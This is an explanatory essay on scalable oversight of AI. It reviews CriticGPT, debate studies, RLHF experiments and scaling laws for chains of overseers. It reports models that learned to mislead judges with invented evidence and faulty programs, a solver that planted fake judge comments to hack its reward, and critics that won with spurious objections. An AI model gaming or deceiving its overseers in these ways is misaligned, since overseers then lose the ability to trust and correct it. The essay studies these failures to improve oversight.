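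People can keep an advantage for longer when they have information the AI can't get. A nurse who has just talked to a patient may know about an allergy that is missing from the record, and no amount of medical skill would let the AI guess it. But this advantage comes from access, so it ends once someone adds the allergy to the record.

### The AI checks better without the person

An AI that checks work well can leave its human user with little to add. In 2024 OpenAI tested this on computer code, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of programs:

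1. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and recorded what each bug was.
2. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code.
3. The researchers trained a model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the model would rank highly.

The contractors could judge the critiques well because they knew where the bugs were. The verifier with the two coloured balls has the same advantage, since she already knows the answer to her question.

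The researchers also asked contractors to review code themselves. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote fewer comments, and also because they had gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. They also say that some people could surely have beaten the models, so the result applies to typical paid reviewers rather than to the best experts.

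Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them, often deleting comments and less often adding them. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. So they helped mostly by removing false alarms. This is useful because a programmer who believes a false alarm may break working code, but it will help less as critics raise fewer of them.

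The critic's training was a valuable procedure. By a rough extrapolation, ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many hidden bugs as the critic. But the critic's training improved the AI, which increased its lead over the people using it.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but more recent results are no more favorable to human reviewers. These include the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and the experiment by Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute.

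Even where human reviewers still improve on the AI, they have time to check very little of its work. At 50 minutes per review, one person can review nine or ten programs in an eight-hour day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions no known research on how people could keep up with AI systems that, for instance, write code and run experiments at scale.

### The judge can't verify the help

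Debates and critiques work by giving the judge something to check, so they are of little use to a judge who can't check it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested AI judges of different strengths on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debaters. On text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the benefit depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better by answering alone than by judging a debate.
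- GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse than it did alone.

Debate seems to have been useful for only a narrow range of judges. The weakest judge probably couldn't use the arguments, and the strongest had as much knowledge as the debaters, so their arguments added little. When the debaters did have a text that the judges couldn't see, debate helped most of the judges, but every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

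The same study let an AI choose which answer to defend, then compared how judges did when it argued unopposed and when it faced an opponent. The AI chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. When it argued unopposed, its wrong choices convinced judges about as easily as its right ones. An opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Because right choices were far more common, the opponent didn't raise the judges' overall accuracy, and it lowered the accuracy of the weaker judges. An opponent could still be useful in training, where rewarding wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

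*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains more exactly when a judge can use a critic. A critic helped the judge on programming and logic problems in three of five pairs of models. The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Change in macro F1 | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
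|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The two pairs that didn't gain are the ones in which the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic to rely on. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough to produce a gain. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

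In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when they saw only the critic's first message and none of the later speeches.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of a useful first message from a critic. The task was to write a program that builds a tree (a branching diagram) with *n* points, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total *s*. The proposed program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested trying *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which is impossible because three points give a total of at least 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

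In another example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but one row relied on a special case that wasn't in the code, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection. A better protocol could have prevented this by requiring the judge to run the program on any input the critic named. That rule works for code but would not help a judge assess an objection to a business plan.

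The successful judges also reached a ceiling, scoring within 3 points of the critic, so an organisation could have got nearly the same accuracy by using the critic's verdict directly. The judge might still protect against a dishonest critic, but the study didn't test that because its critics argued for their own verdicts.

Jiang and colleagues tried to make the judge's task easier by having two AIs cooperate instead of debating. They tested only questions on which the AIs at first disagreed and one of them was right. Cooperation raised the judges' accuracy from 19.6% without help to 62.1%. But the more accurate AI in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so accepting its first answer would have worked slightly better. The judges did better than the more accurate AI with one pair (67.6% to 64.9%) but well below it with the other (56.5% to 64.4%).

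The AIs reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. With stronger judges, ordinary debate did about 3 points better than cooperation. Cooperation can be a sensible way to choose between two honest AIs when nobody knows which is more accurate. But if both settle on the same wrong answer, a judge that accepts nearly every agreement won't catch it.

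### Training teaches the AI to exploit the judge

In the cases so far, the AI has answered without learning from the judge's reactions. But developers also use judgments to train models, and a model can then learn what the judge fails to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually train one model to predict how people will rate an answer, then train a second model to give answers with high predicted ratings.

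The researchers trained small language models on reading questions and programming problems. They hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, and ten students with Python experience, to judge answers the models gave before and after the training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run tests.

Training barely improved the answers, but human judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. On programs, the judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On reading questions, one version of the training raised it from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between the two options. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Nobody had told the models to mislead the judges, but they had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and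 to write faulty programs that passed the judges' tests.

In the programming experiment, the judges were fooled partly because their procedure was predictable. In a pilot, people wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitated human approval fairly well, but it also built a known human weakness into the training. More time, or tests that changed from case to case, might have made the judges harder to fool. Any fixed checklist carries a similar risk, because a model that trains against it for long enough can learn what it leaves out.

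AI judges have similar weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes models that were trained on the verdicts of judges with no answer key and learned to score well without doing the task better, a problem called reward hacking.

### Training with an opponent

Debate is supposed to make such exploitation harder, because an opponent benefits from exposing it. In an early test, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to debate copies of themselves about stories that an AI judge couldn't read, and the judge's accuracy improved. But the debaters again supplied information hidden from the judge and argued for assigned answers, so the study didn't test whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

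Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is the same kind of training with an AI judge in place of human ratings.) They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a copy of the solver criticised the solution before the votes and received the remaining share. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

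Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
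|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that remains safe if they train for too long.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for winning, and late in training it rarely conceded. The word limit worked because the researchers enforced it with a penalty, though they acknowledge that it may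 also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

An extra round of debate, in which the solver replied to the critic, partly made up for a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, it became easier to exploit, and the critic began inventing quotations and errors. Adding the reply raised the solver's accuracy to nearly what it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. This is some of the best evidence that procedure can replace ability in the judge. But the judge's verdicts still got worse as training went on, and the extra round made no difference with the normal judge.

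Other procedures that looked sensible did harm. Showing the judge two solutions to compare made the solver exploit the judge faster, and requiring numbered steps lowered the solver's peak accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training also made a solver more accurate, but its critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems before training. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to point out, so spurious objections may have been its best strategy. The models or the word limits could also explain the difference.

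Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with less compute by generating many solutions to each problem and measuring the accuracy of those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, selecting more strictly by the judge's score produced less accurate solutions, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain. The study covered only 28 problems. Letting the solver reply to the critic reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs, so the best number of rounds may depend on the task.

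### How fast oversight weakens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly an overseer falls behind. They had language models play games in which an overseer tried to stop a usually stronger AI from winning, and rated the models with Elo, the system used in chess. The difference in ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning, by the same formula as for the freestyle players. Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of games.

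Each model had two ratings in a given game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen AI. The researchers compared these with a general rating based on people's votes for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected performance in the game to stay flat at first as general ability increased, then rise, then level off. A model needs some minimum ability to play at all, and beyond a certain point more ability doesn't improve its play.

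In one counting game, for example, two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always stops on 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, because any reply to 16 leaves a number between 17 and 20, from which the player can reach 21. Weak models play badly and stronger ones play better, but once a model has found this strategy, more intelligence can't improve its play.

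The overseer's chance of winning depends less on the gap in general ability than on how much of that gap carries over to the game. Suppose an overseer and an AI would be evenly matched at equal general ability, but the AI is 400 points more capable. If the whole gap carries over, the overseer wins 9% of the time. If only a quarter does, the AI is 100 points ahead in the game, and the overseer wins 36% of the time.

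This suggests that a procedure can help in two ways. It can add a fixed number of points to the overseer's rating. If the overseer is 400 points behind, adding 200 raises the chance of winning from 9% to 24%. This benefit is temporary, because the chance falls back to 9% if the AI then gains another 200 points in the game. A procedure can also use a task in which extra intelligence gives the overseen AI little advantage, and that benefit can last.

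Debate came closest to the second kind. On the main set of questions, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In a game about finding hidden flaws in programs, the overseer improved only slightly with general ability, while the side hiding the flaws improved quickly. That was mostly because more of its attempts worked at all, not because the flaws were harder to detect.

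### Chains of overseers

A trusted AI could check one that is slightly more capable, which would then check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, because every step has to succeed.

For example, suppose that all general ability carries over to the game, and that the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally capable. Crossing a 400-point gap in general ability then works out as follows:

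| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here. Without the initial advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, so a chain can't make up for a task that favours the overseen AI.

Engels and colleagues used their measured ratings to estimate the best result for a 400-point gap in each of four games.

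| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AIs is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which member of a group is a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI under control in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is the least impressive because a judge tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, but their results are close to the 9% that a player rated 400 points below the opponent would ordinarily get. The estimates fall further for larger rating gaps.

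These figures are too uncertain to use as forecasts. They come from extending straight lines, fitted to a few games, beyond the models tested, which are now well out of date. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. The estimates also treat the steps of a chain as independent, although an error at one step could make later errors more likely.

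### What games between AIs can say about people

We can't place people on these curves, because nobody has given doctors or programmers a chatbot rating. The curves also describe overseers that improve with each generation of models. People improve with training and practice, but a new model doesn't make its human overseer more capable, so the gap between overseer and model will probably grow faster for people than for AI overseers.

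People may also make different mistakes from AI judges. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data, so the failures they saw may differ from those of a person overseeing a far more capable AI. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped people with false beliefs but not Claude Sonnet 4 when it was told to hold the same beliefs. If people's mistakes do differ from an AI's, that is a reason to keep some people among the judges even when the AI is more accurate on average.

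The AI-only results are more directly relevant if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, which Kenton and colleagues suggest is realistic. People would then matter most at the start of the chain, where the AI is still weak enough for them to check, and in writing the rules for later steps. If they wrongly trusted the first AI, it would go on to judge its successor.
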